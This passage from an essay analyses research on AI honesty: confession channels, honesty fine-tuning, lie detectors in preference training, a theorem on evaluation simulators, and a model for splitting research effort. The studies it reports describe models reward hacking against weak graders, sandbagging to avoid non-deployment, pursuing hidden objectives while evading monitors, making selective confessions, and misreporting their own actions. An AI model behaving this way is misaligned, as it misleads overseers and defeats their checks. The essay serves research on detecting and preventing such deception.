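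OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all its answers, including those that followed the instructions, so it is a poor measure of how often a violation goes unconfessed. According to Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior*, the average probability of a confession was 74.3%, and it was at least half in 11 of 12 sets of tests.

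If the 74.3% refers to answers that broke the instructions, the two figures are consistent with about 17 of every 100 answers breaking them and the model confessing to about 13 of those, though averages over different tests don't combine exactly. On this reading, roughly a quarter of violations went unconfessed. The rate also varied between tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that the model confessed to nearly 90% of its rule-breaking in some tests of hacking.

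*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat in its answer and then admit it to a judge that is as easy to fool as the grader. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can easily admit the trick and point to the line of code that performs it, and the judge can easily check that line. If the judge accepts such admissions 90% of the time, training favours admitting the trick.

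OpenAI tested this by training a model against a judge that was bad at counting words. One user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. During training, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers. The same weak judge assessed the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it was not simply confessing to everything.

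### What the missed confessions have in common

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That would make sense if a model can only confess what it knows. A model that knowingly labels a sentence with the wrong word count can admit it, but one that miscounts and believes its count will honestly but wrongly report that it followed the instruction.

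The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a model conceals something in its confession. A model that cheated and hid it would produce the same report as one that hadn't noticed its mistake. Telling them apart requires establishing what the model knew, which existing tests can't always do.

One test fits the explanation less well. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to underperform. After a newer round of confession training, its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Barak and colleagues read them and found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting incorrect answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the threshold. If the model knew its reason, these confessions were selective rather than confused.

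Selective reports also weaken the argument that honesty is easier than lying. In confession training, the reward model scores only how well a report supports its claims, so nobody needs to know whether the model really followed its instructions. OpenAI assumes that a model can generally give a truthful account with evidence more easily than it can invent a coherent false one. That seems right for an elaborate lie, but a model can leave something out without inventing anything. If the reward model cannot detect the omission, "I followed every instruction" may be both the easiest report to write and the best rewarded.

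Training without such labels lets a laboratory ask for confessions on all its training tasks, not just the few whose answers it knows. Confessions can also work when a model writes no reasoning before it answers. They are less useful for revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about. In OpenAI's early comparisons, a monitor was often less accurate when it saw the confession instead of the model's written reasoning, though some of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which a confession isn't designed to report.

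A confession doesn't correct the answer. The user who wanted alternating sentences still gets the wrong letter, and a laboratory that wants a better one has to change how it rewards the answer. But lowering the reward for any answer whose confession admits cheating would penalize the model for confessing, removing the separation between the two rewards that gave it an incentive to be honest.

### Fine-tuning on admissions

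A simpler method is to train a model to imitate examples of honest admissions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans* with 385 general-knowledge questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The questions were at high-school level, so GPT-4.1, the model they trained, presumably knew which answers were false. If the questions had been too hard for it, the training would have taught it to admit errors it could not detect.

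The team then gave the model long tasks of 20–150 turns, with instructions to pursue a secret objective and keep it confidential. In one task, it had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective when asked afterwards. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and when it had no hidden objective, it falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

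Training on 770 short examples about facts changed how the model answered questions about secret instructions. The secret was in the prompt, so the training only had to get the model to report information it already had. But the model still pursued the hidden objectives about as successfully as before and evaded a monitor about as often.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared many such methods for Anthropic on five groups of dishonest answers from Claude models. Two groups, which included some of the MASK examples, came from ordinary models under pressure to lie. The other three came from models that Anthropic had trained to conceal a goal, an ability or an instruction. None of the methods could use labelled examples from these five settings, because a laboratory wouldn't have such examples for the questions that matter most.

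Fine-tuning the models on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. The share reached 65% when a new prompt also told the models that only honest text was allowed. Fine-tuning on computer code or ordinary web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from the models forgetting their training to lie.

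The clearest evidence that a model knew what it was hiding came from the concealed instructions. The team encrypted each instruction by shifting every letter 19 places along the alphabet, then trained a model to obey the instruction and deny that there was one. The model also obeyed encrypted instructions it had never seen, so it must have been able to read them. An overseer who didn't know the cipher could not have told whether its denials were true. After honesty training, the model correctly reported that one such instruction was to "treat each moment like high drama". The honest examples contained nothing about the cipher, so they could not have taught the model to read it.

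In other settings, it was less clear whether the model knew the truth. One model was password-locked, so it solved mathematics problems well only with the password. The team had it continue conversations in which it had given a wrong solution without the password, and the user it imagined objected 77% of the time. The imagined user also objected to 40% of correct solutions, so the objections don't establish that the model knew when it was wrong. Results were worst for the model with a hidden goal, whose honesty rate reached 36% with fine-tuning and 10% with prompting. The team couldn't be sure how well this model understood its own goal, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 64% after fine-tuning was concealment and how much was ignorance.

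Lie detection was harder to improve than honesty. Quoting a model's statement back to it and asking whether it contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and using the honesty-trained version as the judge raised this to 0.88. Training a model to tell a particular lie apparently didn't teach it to defend that lie in every context. More complicated methods did worse, including probes, which the team dropped after poor early results.

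Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a separate "honest-only" mode, similar to the separate channel for confessions. The two modes were poorly separated. The models sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training that mode to be honest made the ordinary mode more honest too. The spread of honesty is welcome, but it suggests that rewarding dishonesty in ordinary answers could also make models less honest in a channel reserved for honest reports. Dishonesty did not spread this way in OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge, though that experiment was small.

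### Lie detectors in the training data

A laboratory that trusts its lie detector could use it to decide which answers to reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with about 65,000 examples. Each example has a prompt that gives a model some facts and a user's question about one of them, along with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the model is told that an app has shown unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

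The experiment assumed that expensive evaluators could recognise the lies and that cheap ones preferred the deceptive replies. It used the expensive evaluators' labels on 5% of the examples to train a probe as a lie detector. The detector then checked the remaining examples, and any it flagged as lies went to an expensive evaluator. A truthful reply earned 1 point, a detected lie earned −1, and an undetected lie earned 2.

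These rewards determined how often the simulated evaluators chose each reply, using the formula that turns scores into preferences in RLHF. The evaluators preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time. The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its formula yields 12%. Undetected deception therefore remained the behaviour with the highest reward, however good the detector was.

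Some settings produced models that lied in more than 85% of their replies, while others produced models that lied in less than 25%. The next table shows three of the results. The "own attempts" method has the model write several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score highest. The "fixed examples" method trains the model only on the pairs of replies already in the data.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's replies |
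|---|---|---|
| Own attempts | 95% | 8% |
| Own attempts | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed examples | 82% | 15% |

The accuracy of the detector mattered most when the model learned from its own attempts. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a lie picked at random earns an average of

2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d.

An average lie earns less than the 1 point for the truth whenever d, the share of lies the detector catches, exceeds one-third. At 57%, it earns only 0.29 points, but the model still lied 93% of the time because training reinforced the particular lies that the detector missed, each of which earned 2 points. With a 95% detector, undetected lies still earned the most, but the examples contained so few that the reward model apparently never learned to favour them.

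Exploration explains why the two training methods gave different results. A model that tries many replies and sees which ones score well can discover what the detector misses, while a model that learns from fixed pairs gets little information about this. As the detector got worse, the model trained on fixed pairs gradually lied more often because more of the preferred examples were lies, but it seemed largely unable to tailor its lies to the detector. Both methods used the same examples and preferences, so the difference comes from the training method alone.

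Keeping the model close to its starting point also reduced deception. Meta had already trained the underlying Llama models to be honest, and the reward included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in RLHF. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of replies were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, while a strong penalty pushed the rate of lying towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the size of the penalty mattered much less.

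Accepting more false alarms can help a laboratory make a lie detector more sensitive. In this experiment, the detector caught about 68% of lies when set to flag 1 in 1,000 honest replies, and about 91% when set to flag 10 in 1,000. That increase was enough to shift the resulting models from mostly deceptive to mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted model. They also recommend a second monitor, not used in the labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

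These thresholds may not hold in other settings. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Larger models tend to be easier to probe, but they may also learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studies a more realistic programming task, where cheating arises without a direct reward for harmful output, and also finds that training against a detector can produce either honesty or concealment. A strong enough detector penalty, combined with keeping the model close to its starting version, could again lead to honesty.

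The detector also had an advantage in all of Cundy and Gleave's examples, because the truth was in the prompt and each lie directly contradicted it. When a model bluffs, it has no contrary belief for a lie detector to find. The detector would not flag the bluff, and the cheap evaluator would approve it if it was convincing. Using a lie detector to label the data would therefore do little against noisy-observer exploitation. It would also miss many cases where the model knowingly misleads by omission because, as Anthropic has pointed out, a detector scores only what a model asserts.

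### Why feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

Better judges and detectors would make these methods more reliable, but a theorem by Friedl and colleagues limits what any reward based on behaviour can guarantee. It has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the model's answers and on what the evaluator can observe. An answer earns the reward if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
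2. In every situation that occurs during training, the evaluator's best guess is true.
3. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator's best guess would be false.
4. The training procedure is indifferent between models that earn the highest possible reward throughout training, so it may produce any of them.

Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, a model that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept, instead of an honest model.

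In the proof, a model can aim to give either the true answer or the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator's guess is always correct during training, so both goals lead to the same answers and earn the full reward. Training may therefore produce a model that aims for the evaluator's guess. When the evaluator is wrong, that model gives the evaluator's mistaken answer, even if it knows the truth.

Suppose a model is being trained to label programs as correct or flawed, and an engineer checks its labels on 1,000 programs without making a mistake. A model that reports whether each program works and a model that predicts what the engineer will conclude would both score 1,000. Their labels would differ only on programs with flaws too well hidden for the engineer to find, and the training data contains no such programs.

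Adding such programs would not help, because the engineer would mark some flawed ones as correct. An honest model would lose points on those, while a simulator that had learned the pattern in the engineer's mistakes would not, so the simulator would score higher instead of tying. Training may not favour honesty if the laboratory leaves the hard cases out, and it favours dishonesty if the laboratory includes them. To fix this through the evaluator, the laboratory would have to find one who judges those cases correctly.

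Economists have designed rules that make honesty the best strategy, such as a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Friedl and colleagues explain why such rules are not enough to make a model report honestly. The auction works because the winner receives the object and pays for it. A deployed model gets no reward for answering its user honestly, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

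The same limit applies to confessions. Wherever the judge of the confessions is right, a model that writes whatever the judge will accept does as well in training as one that confesses honestly. The limit also applies to the detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. That detector used internal activity, but the activity came from the original model as it processed each reply, not from the model in training, so the detector's result depended only on the text of the reply.

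### What the missing guarantee leaves possible

The theorem shows that honesty training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. A procedure that produced an honest model 999 times in 1,000 would still lack a guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that training will fail.

Indifference is the premise least likely to hold in real training. A laboratory starts with a particular model and changes it gradually, often with a penalty for changing it too much. One of the two goals might also be easier to learn than the other. Cundy and Gleave got very different rates of lying from the same preferences by changing the training method, so the choice of procedure can matter. If a laboratory found a procedure that reliably favoured honest models, the theorem would not apply to that procedure.

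It is hard to show that a procedure has this property. The honesty methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison carried over to new situations, including one where an overseer could not have read the secret. But the researchers had the key to the cipher, so they could check the result. For a fact that nobody can check, a laboratory has to assume that honesty carries over as it did in checkable test cases like this one. Many successes in such tests would be good evidence for that assumption, though not proof. The evidence would be weaker if the model could tell which questions its evaluators were able to check.

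The theorem also doesn't cover feedback based on the internal activity of the model being trained, because that feedback doesn't depend only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest it as a direction for future work. It doesn't guarantee honest reports either, since a readout can be wrong and training can change the activity it reads.

### When the model does not know the answer

Training a model to give its honest best guess does not make it more accurate if it has no idea what the answer is. But the history model, for example, could still report that it made up a page reference, which would warn the evaluator not to trust the answer.

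Confession training directly rewards a model for admitting uncertainty, because its report has to list uncertainties as well as broken instructions. Models that admit ignorance more often can make far fewer errors. In figures that OpenAI published with *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions on a factual test and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The two models answered similar shares correctly (22% and 24%).

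These gains are limited by what the model knows about itself. A model that doesn't recognize it is guessing rather than recalling a fact can't report the guess, and most of the failures to confess in OpenAI's work were of this kind.

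## How to divide effort when the case is uncertain

A laboratory that can't tell whether its model knew the truth still has to decide how much researcher time and checked data to put into better evaluation and how much into elicitation and honesty training. A small calculation shows which facts this decision depends on.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. Let p be the probability that the model knows the truth, g the share of effort that goes to evaluation, and e = 1 − g the share that goes to elicitation and honesty. The value of the work is

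V = (1 − p)√g + p(0.4√g + √e).

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort brings twice the benefit. If the model doesn't know the truth, only evaluation helps. If it does know, both kinds of work help, but evaluation is 40% as effective because subtler misreports may survive it. The laboratory would get a value of 1 by putting all its effort into evaluation when the model doesn't know the truth.

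Collecting the terms gives V = G√g + E√e, where G = 1 − 0.6p is the average worth of evaluation and E = p is that of elicitation. At the best split, a little more effort on either side brings the same return, so G/(2√g) = E/(2√e), and therefore

g/e = (G/E)².

| Probability that the model knows (p) | G | E | Best share for evaluation | Value at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 88% | 0.87 |
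| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 66% | 0.86 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 41% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 14% | 1.08 |

Evaluation has some value whether or not the model knows the truth, so an even split is best at p = 0.625 rather than 0.5. A laboratory that was certain its model knew the truth would still put 14% of its effort into evaluation.

The exact split matters much less than giving both sides some effort. At p = 0.5, dividing the effort evenly gives 0.85 instead of the optimal 0.86, so a laboratory gains almost nothing by arguing over whether evaluation should get 55% or 65%. Putting all the effort into evaluation gives only 0.70, and putting it all into elicitation gives 0.50. Starting from all evaluation, moving 5% of the effort to elicitation raises the result from 0.70 to 0.79, more than half of the possible improvement.

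That last figure probably overstates what small teams can achieve. With square-root returns, the first hour of work is the most productive, but one person working on probes for a month may produce nothing usable. A laboratory too small to support both kinds of work might do better to rely on another group's work for one of them, such as a published detector.

A badly wrong estimate of p lowers the result more. A laboratory that splits its effort for p = 0.3 when the true value is 0.7 gets 0.79 instead of 0.91.

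### What a test would be worth

Suppose the laboratory starts at p = 0.5 and can run a perfect test before it divides its effort. Half the time, it learns that the model is ignorant, puts all its effort into evaluation and gets a value of 1. The other half, it learns that the model knows, puts 14% into evaluation and gets 1.08. The test raises the expected value from 0.86 to 1.04.

With that gain, the laboratory could spend as much as 31% of its budget on the test and still break even, because 69% would remain and 1.04 × √0.69 is about 0.86.

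Real tests are weaker, especially when the result is negative, because all of them can miss the same hidden belief. Suppose a test detects knowledge in half of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A positive result raises p from 0.5 to 0.91, and the best share of effort for evaluation drops to 20%. A negative result lowers p only to 0.34, so evaluation gets 84% and elicitation still gets 16%. The expected value with the test rises to 0.91, and the laboratory should spend no more than about a tenth of its budget on it.

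The timing of a result matters as much as its accuracy. If it arrives after the laboratory has hired its probe team and signed contracts for human evaluators, it can't inform this decision because the laboratory can no longer act on it.

### Changing the assumptions

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful, and some of them matter a great deal because the formula squares G and E.

| Changed assumption | p | Best share for evaluation, before → after |
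|---|---|---|
| Elicitation works half as well | 0.5 | 66% → 89% |
| Elicitation also brings 0.2√e when the model is ignorant | 0.3 | 88% → 78% |
| Correcting a knowing misreport is worth three times as much | 0.3 | 88% → 58% |
| Evaluation is 10% as effective, not 40%, when the model knows | 0.7 | 41% → 22% |
| Elicitation pays off later, when p will be 0.7 | 0.3 | 88% → 58% |

The first row is probably the most important. Two people who agree about how often models know the truth can still disagree about how to divide effort, because one of them trusts probes and honesty training more. In the second row, elicitation gets credit for getting a model that doesn't know the truth to say that it is guessing.

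This analysis also assumes that the AI model knows the truth about either everything it gets wrong or none of it. A laboratory is more likely to face a mixture. If p stands for the share of failures in which the model knows the truth, the best split of effort stays the same, but diagnosis loses most of its value. If the laboratory discovers that half of the failures are of this kind, it is still at 66% and still has both kinds to deal with. If it was unsure whether the share was 30% or 70%, finding out would raise the expected value only from 0.86 to 0.89. Sorting individual failures is still useful, because it shows which answers an elicitation method might correct.

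Misleading answers may deserve extra weight when the model knows the truth, because it can then choose what to misreport. How much extra weight is a judgment about harm, which experiments on lie detectors will not settle.

Rising capability probably pushes p up, even if models become no more inclined to mislead. Suppose a model gives 100 convincing wrong answers, 30 of them knowingly. A more capable successor learns the truth in 50 of the other 70 cases and reports it. Only 50 wrong answers remain, and the model knows the truth in 30 of them, so p has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. The total has halved, which is good news, but evaluation alone now suits the remainder less well. (If users respond by asking harder questions, p may fall again.)

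Evaluators can also have a harder job when a model is more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on OpenAI's proposed limits for highly capable systems, describes the company's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI wants the conditions for crossing the first capability limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

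Long lead times have two opposite effects. If elicitation takes three years to mature, the laboratory should fund it according to the p it expects in three years. The last row of the table assumes the later benefit counts in full. But if there is only a 50% chance the methods will be ready in time, E halves and the share for evaluation returns to 85%.

The two kinds of work share some inputs. When specialists establish the right answers to a few thousand hard questions, the laboratory can use those answers to train a grader, fit a probe and test whether honesty training worked. Suppose p is 0.5 and the laboratory spends 20% of the budget on such answers, 59% on evaluation and 21% on elicitation. Each kind of work can then use its own share plus the common 20%, and the value rises from 0.86 to 0.94. That is almost half the gain from a perfect test, and it doesn't depend on resolving the uncertainty.

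This sum leaves out a risk of sharing. If the specialists make a systematic mistake, the grader and the probe will both learn it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The laboratory therefore needs some answers that neither team has used and that come from different people.

### Which work should come first

People who work on misleading AI answers rarely argue in exactly these terms, but laboratories have taken positions close to each of the three priorities.

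Google DeepMind comes closest to putting evaluation first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates "misalignment", in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from "mistakes", in which it doesn't realise it is causing harm. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that hold up under human scrutiny. The paper concentrates on misalignment and leaves mistakes out of scope, which in the mathematical model above would mean a high value of p or a heavy weight on knowing misreports. But its plan for misalignment begins with good oversight. It describes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, as a field that could strengthen other defences but was still "quite nascent".

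Their main reason is that very powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030, and approaches with stronger guarantees might not be ready by then. They therefore prefer "anytime" methods, which a developer can add to its existing training process at short notice. They still consider slower research worth funding, but not as a developer's main defence.

The case for evaluation is even stronger when it is unclear whether the model knows the truth. Better grading helps in either case, and the laboratory can check on held-out tests whether it worked. It also produces the checked answers needed to train a probe.

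An obvious objection is that evaluators will eventually be unable to judge a system's answers. Shah and colleagues accept that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens, and they want AI systems to help, for instance through debate. The aim is to judge an output as well as someone who understood all of the system's reasons for producing it. Evaluation then partly becomes elicitation, because the overseer relies on a model to report what it knows. They also warn that an AI monitor might itself be misaligned and withhold what it finds.

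Their treatment of mistakes is less convincing here. They expect ordinary safety engineering such as testing to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, because no adversary is involved. Noisy-observer exploitation doesn't fit that description, because training has favoured the mistakes that the evaluator misses, so a laboratory can't treat these errors as a matter for routine quality control.

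The argument for putting elicitation first goes back to the diamond in the vault, where people could learn the fact they cared about only from the AI. Among the laboratories, Anthropic came closest to making this argument, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It called its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a network's computation into algorithms that people can understand, "a big, risky bet". It reasoned that if better supervision succeeded, the resulting models would appear safe even on very hard tests, but might only be playing along. Anthropic thought that other approaches could hardly tell such models from safe ones, and that interpretability could do so with great difficulty.

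This is a good reason to do some elicitation work, but a weaker reason to prioritize it over other work. The same document calls scaled-up supervision possibly the most promising approach to training systems that exceed human abilities. Anthropic also promised to change direction if other work looked better. Two years later, Shah and colleagues judged that interpretability could not yet be used to check whether a model's explanation reflected its actual reasoning.

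Readouts have since come into practical use as alarms, which is a more modest purpose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the internal activity of OpenAI's models at every fragment of text they generate and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. This doesn't show that anyone can tell from the activations whether an answer to an uncheckable question is true.

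Anthropic's 2023 document also contains the clearest argument for diagnosing the problem first. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient for safety. In the intermediate scenario, safety takes a major scientific effort, and in the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic expected that improving its existing training methods would help a lot in the easier intermediate cases and that interpretability would be the most promising approach in the harder ones, so finding out which scenario held was "one of our top priorities".

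Anthropic was uncertain about how hard safety is, rather than whether a model knew a particular answer, but the same reasoning applies. The 0.18 that a perfect test adds is a crude measure of how strong that reasoning is. But the available tests are far from perfect, most laboratories face a mixture of failures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Research into diagnosis could also continue indefinitely while the model keeps misleading people.

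On balance, a short diagnosis with a fixed budget should come first, followed by a larger effort on evaluation. Elicitation should run on a small scale from the start. Checks that take an afternoon, such as reading the complete prompt, are worth doing whatever p is. A tenth of the budget is a sensible limit for further diagnosis if p = 0.5 and the tests are roughly as good as assumed above. Funding for elicitation should not wait for certainty, because the methods take a long time to develop and would arrive late in the case that needs them.

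### What laboratories have published

Anthropic's document dates from March 2023, so it shows only how the company reasoned then. Besides interpretability and supervision, Anthropic's planned "portfolio" included rewarding sound methods instead of results, studying how training shapes a model's behaviour, and deliberately producing dangerous traits in small models to study those traits. Anthropic assigned no probabilities to the three scenarios and no shares of money or staff to the projects, but it expected to "rapidly adjust" its allocation as evidence came in.

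Shah and colleagues set out a more definite order of work. The first line of defence is oversight, training on the resulting judgments, and a search for situations where training needs more oversight. The second uses monitoring and restrictions on what the model can access to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway. They give no percentages for any of this in their summary.

The 2026 documents are more about controlling particular training runs. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably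 safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, to training.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the guidelines, several of which concern evaluation. Developers should review their training data with AI agents and by hand, and tune graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress.

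One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, which protects elicitation but weakens evaluation. A grader that read the reasoning would presumably catch more cheating today, but training would then reward models for leaving evidence of cheating out of it. Shah and colleagues give the same warning about using a monitor as a training signal. The decision model omits this effect because it assumes that effort on one side never damages the other, but in practice a laboratory can lose a diagnostic tool by using it for grading.

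Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* from his newsletter thezvi, calls the full list a good one to aim for but doubts that following all of it would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This would help in uncertain cases, because an attempt often shows what the model knew, and a log of only completed harm would leave out blocked attempts.

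According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), the company uses fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolating and monitoring a model during training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment. A laboratory that can't tell whether its model knows the truth can therefore put effort into limiting the consequences of a wrong answer, a third option that the decision model leaves out.

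OpenAI has also brought in outsiders, signing agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Together they cover behaviour, incentives and internal activity, which is sensible when OpenAI doesn't know which kind of failure it has.

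These documents don't report how any laboratory divides its effort between evaluation and elicitation. Apollo's figure of six people covers a single project. The closest figure is Help Net Security's report that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, but that measures the computing used to operate a safeguard, not a share of research. An outsider can't use these documents to judge whether a laboratory is near the model's recommended 66% at p = 0.5, or even whether it is above or below that figure.

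### Rules for moving effort

A few rules hold under most of the assumptions considered. The laboratory should fund both kinds of work, pay first for checked answers that both can use, and withhold some of those answers from both teams. It should keep readouts and written reasoning out of the reward unless it has another way to learn what the model knows. It should also estimate p separately for each kind of failure and again for each new model, since the old figure may no longer apply.

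Beyond that, the split should follow what the laboratory observes.

| Observation | Move effort towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer becomes right once the missing text or file is in its prompt | Evaluation, and better inputs | The model lacked information and had nothing to reveal |
| Scores on the tests used for the reward rise, but held-out scores don't | Evaluation | Training is exploiting the grader, whatever the model knows |
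| New kinds of failure appear that no existing test covers | Evaluation | Neither grading nor diagnosis can work on failures nobody is measuring |
| The model gives the right answer when it has no reason to mislead | Elicitation and honesty | The knowledge is there and the model can express it |
| The model misdescribes its own actions | Elicitation and honesty | The record of those actions is usually in its input |
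| Specialists with ample time can't settle the answer | Elicitation and honesty | More spending on evaluators won't help |
| A probe misses misreports of facts that researchers put in the prompt | Honesty training, or a different readout | The probe is at fault, so its silence elsewhere means little |
| The model recognises tests | Monitoring of ordinary use | Its behaviour in tests is poor evidence in both directions |

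OpenAI faced two of these situations in 2026. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, it saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations, improve monitoring and do further alignment work before restoring limited access.

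The other was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. A model's input normally includes its own actions, so ignorance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a wrong historical date, though a model can lose track of what it did over a very long task. A laboratory in this position should check whether the relevant action was still in the model's input when it wrote the report. If it was, most of the new effort should go into honest reporting. Comparing reports with the log would also help and takes little effort, though it won't stop selective reports.

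An observation should move the split more when one explanation predicts it much better than the other does. Suppose the laboratory starts at p = 0.5 and sees something three times as likely if the model knows the truth as if it doesn't. Then p rises to 0.75, and the best share for evaluation falls from 66% to 35%. An equally strong observation for the other explanation would instead lower p from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise the share to 92%. Researchers can't change specialities every week, so it makes sense for a laboratory to move its computing budget and checked data first, and its people only after several observations favour the same explanation.
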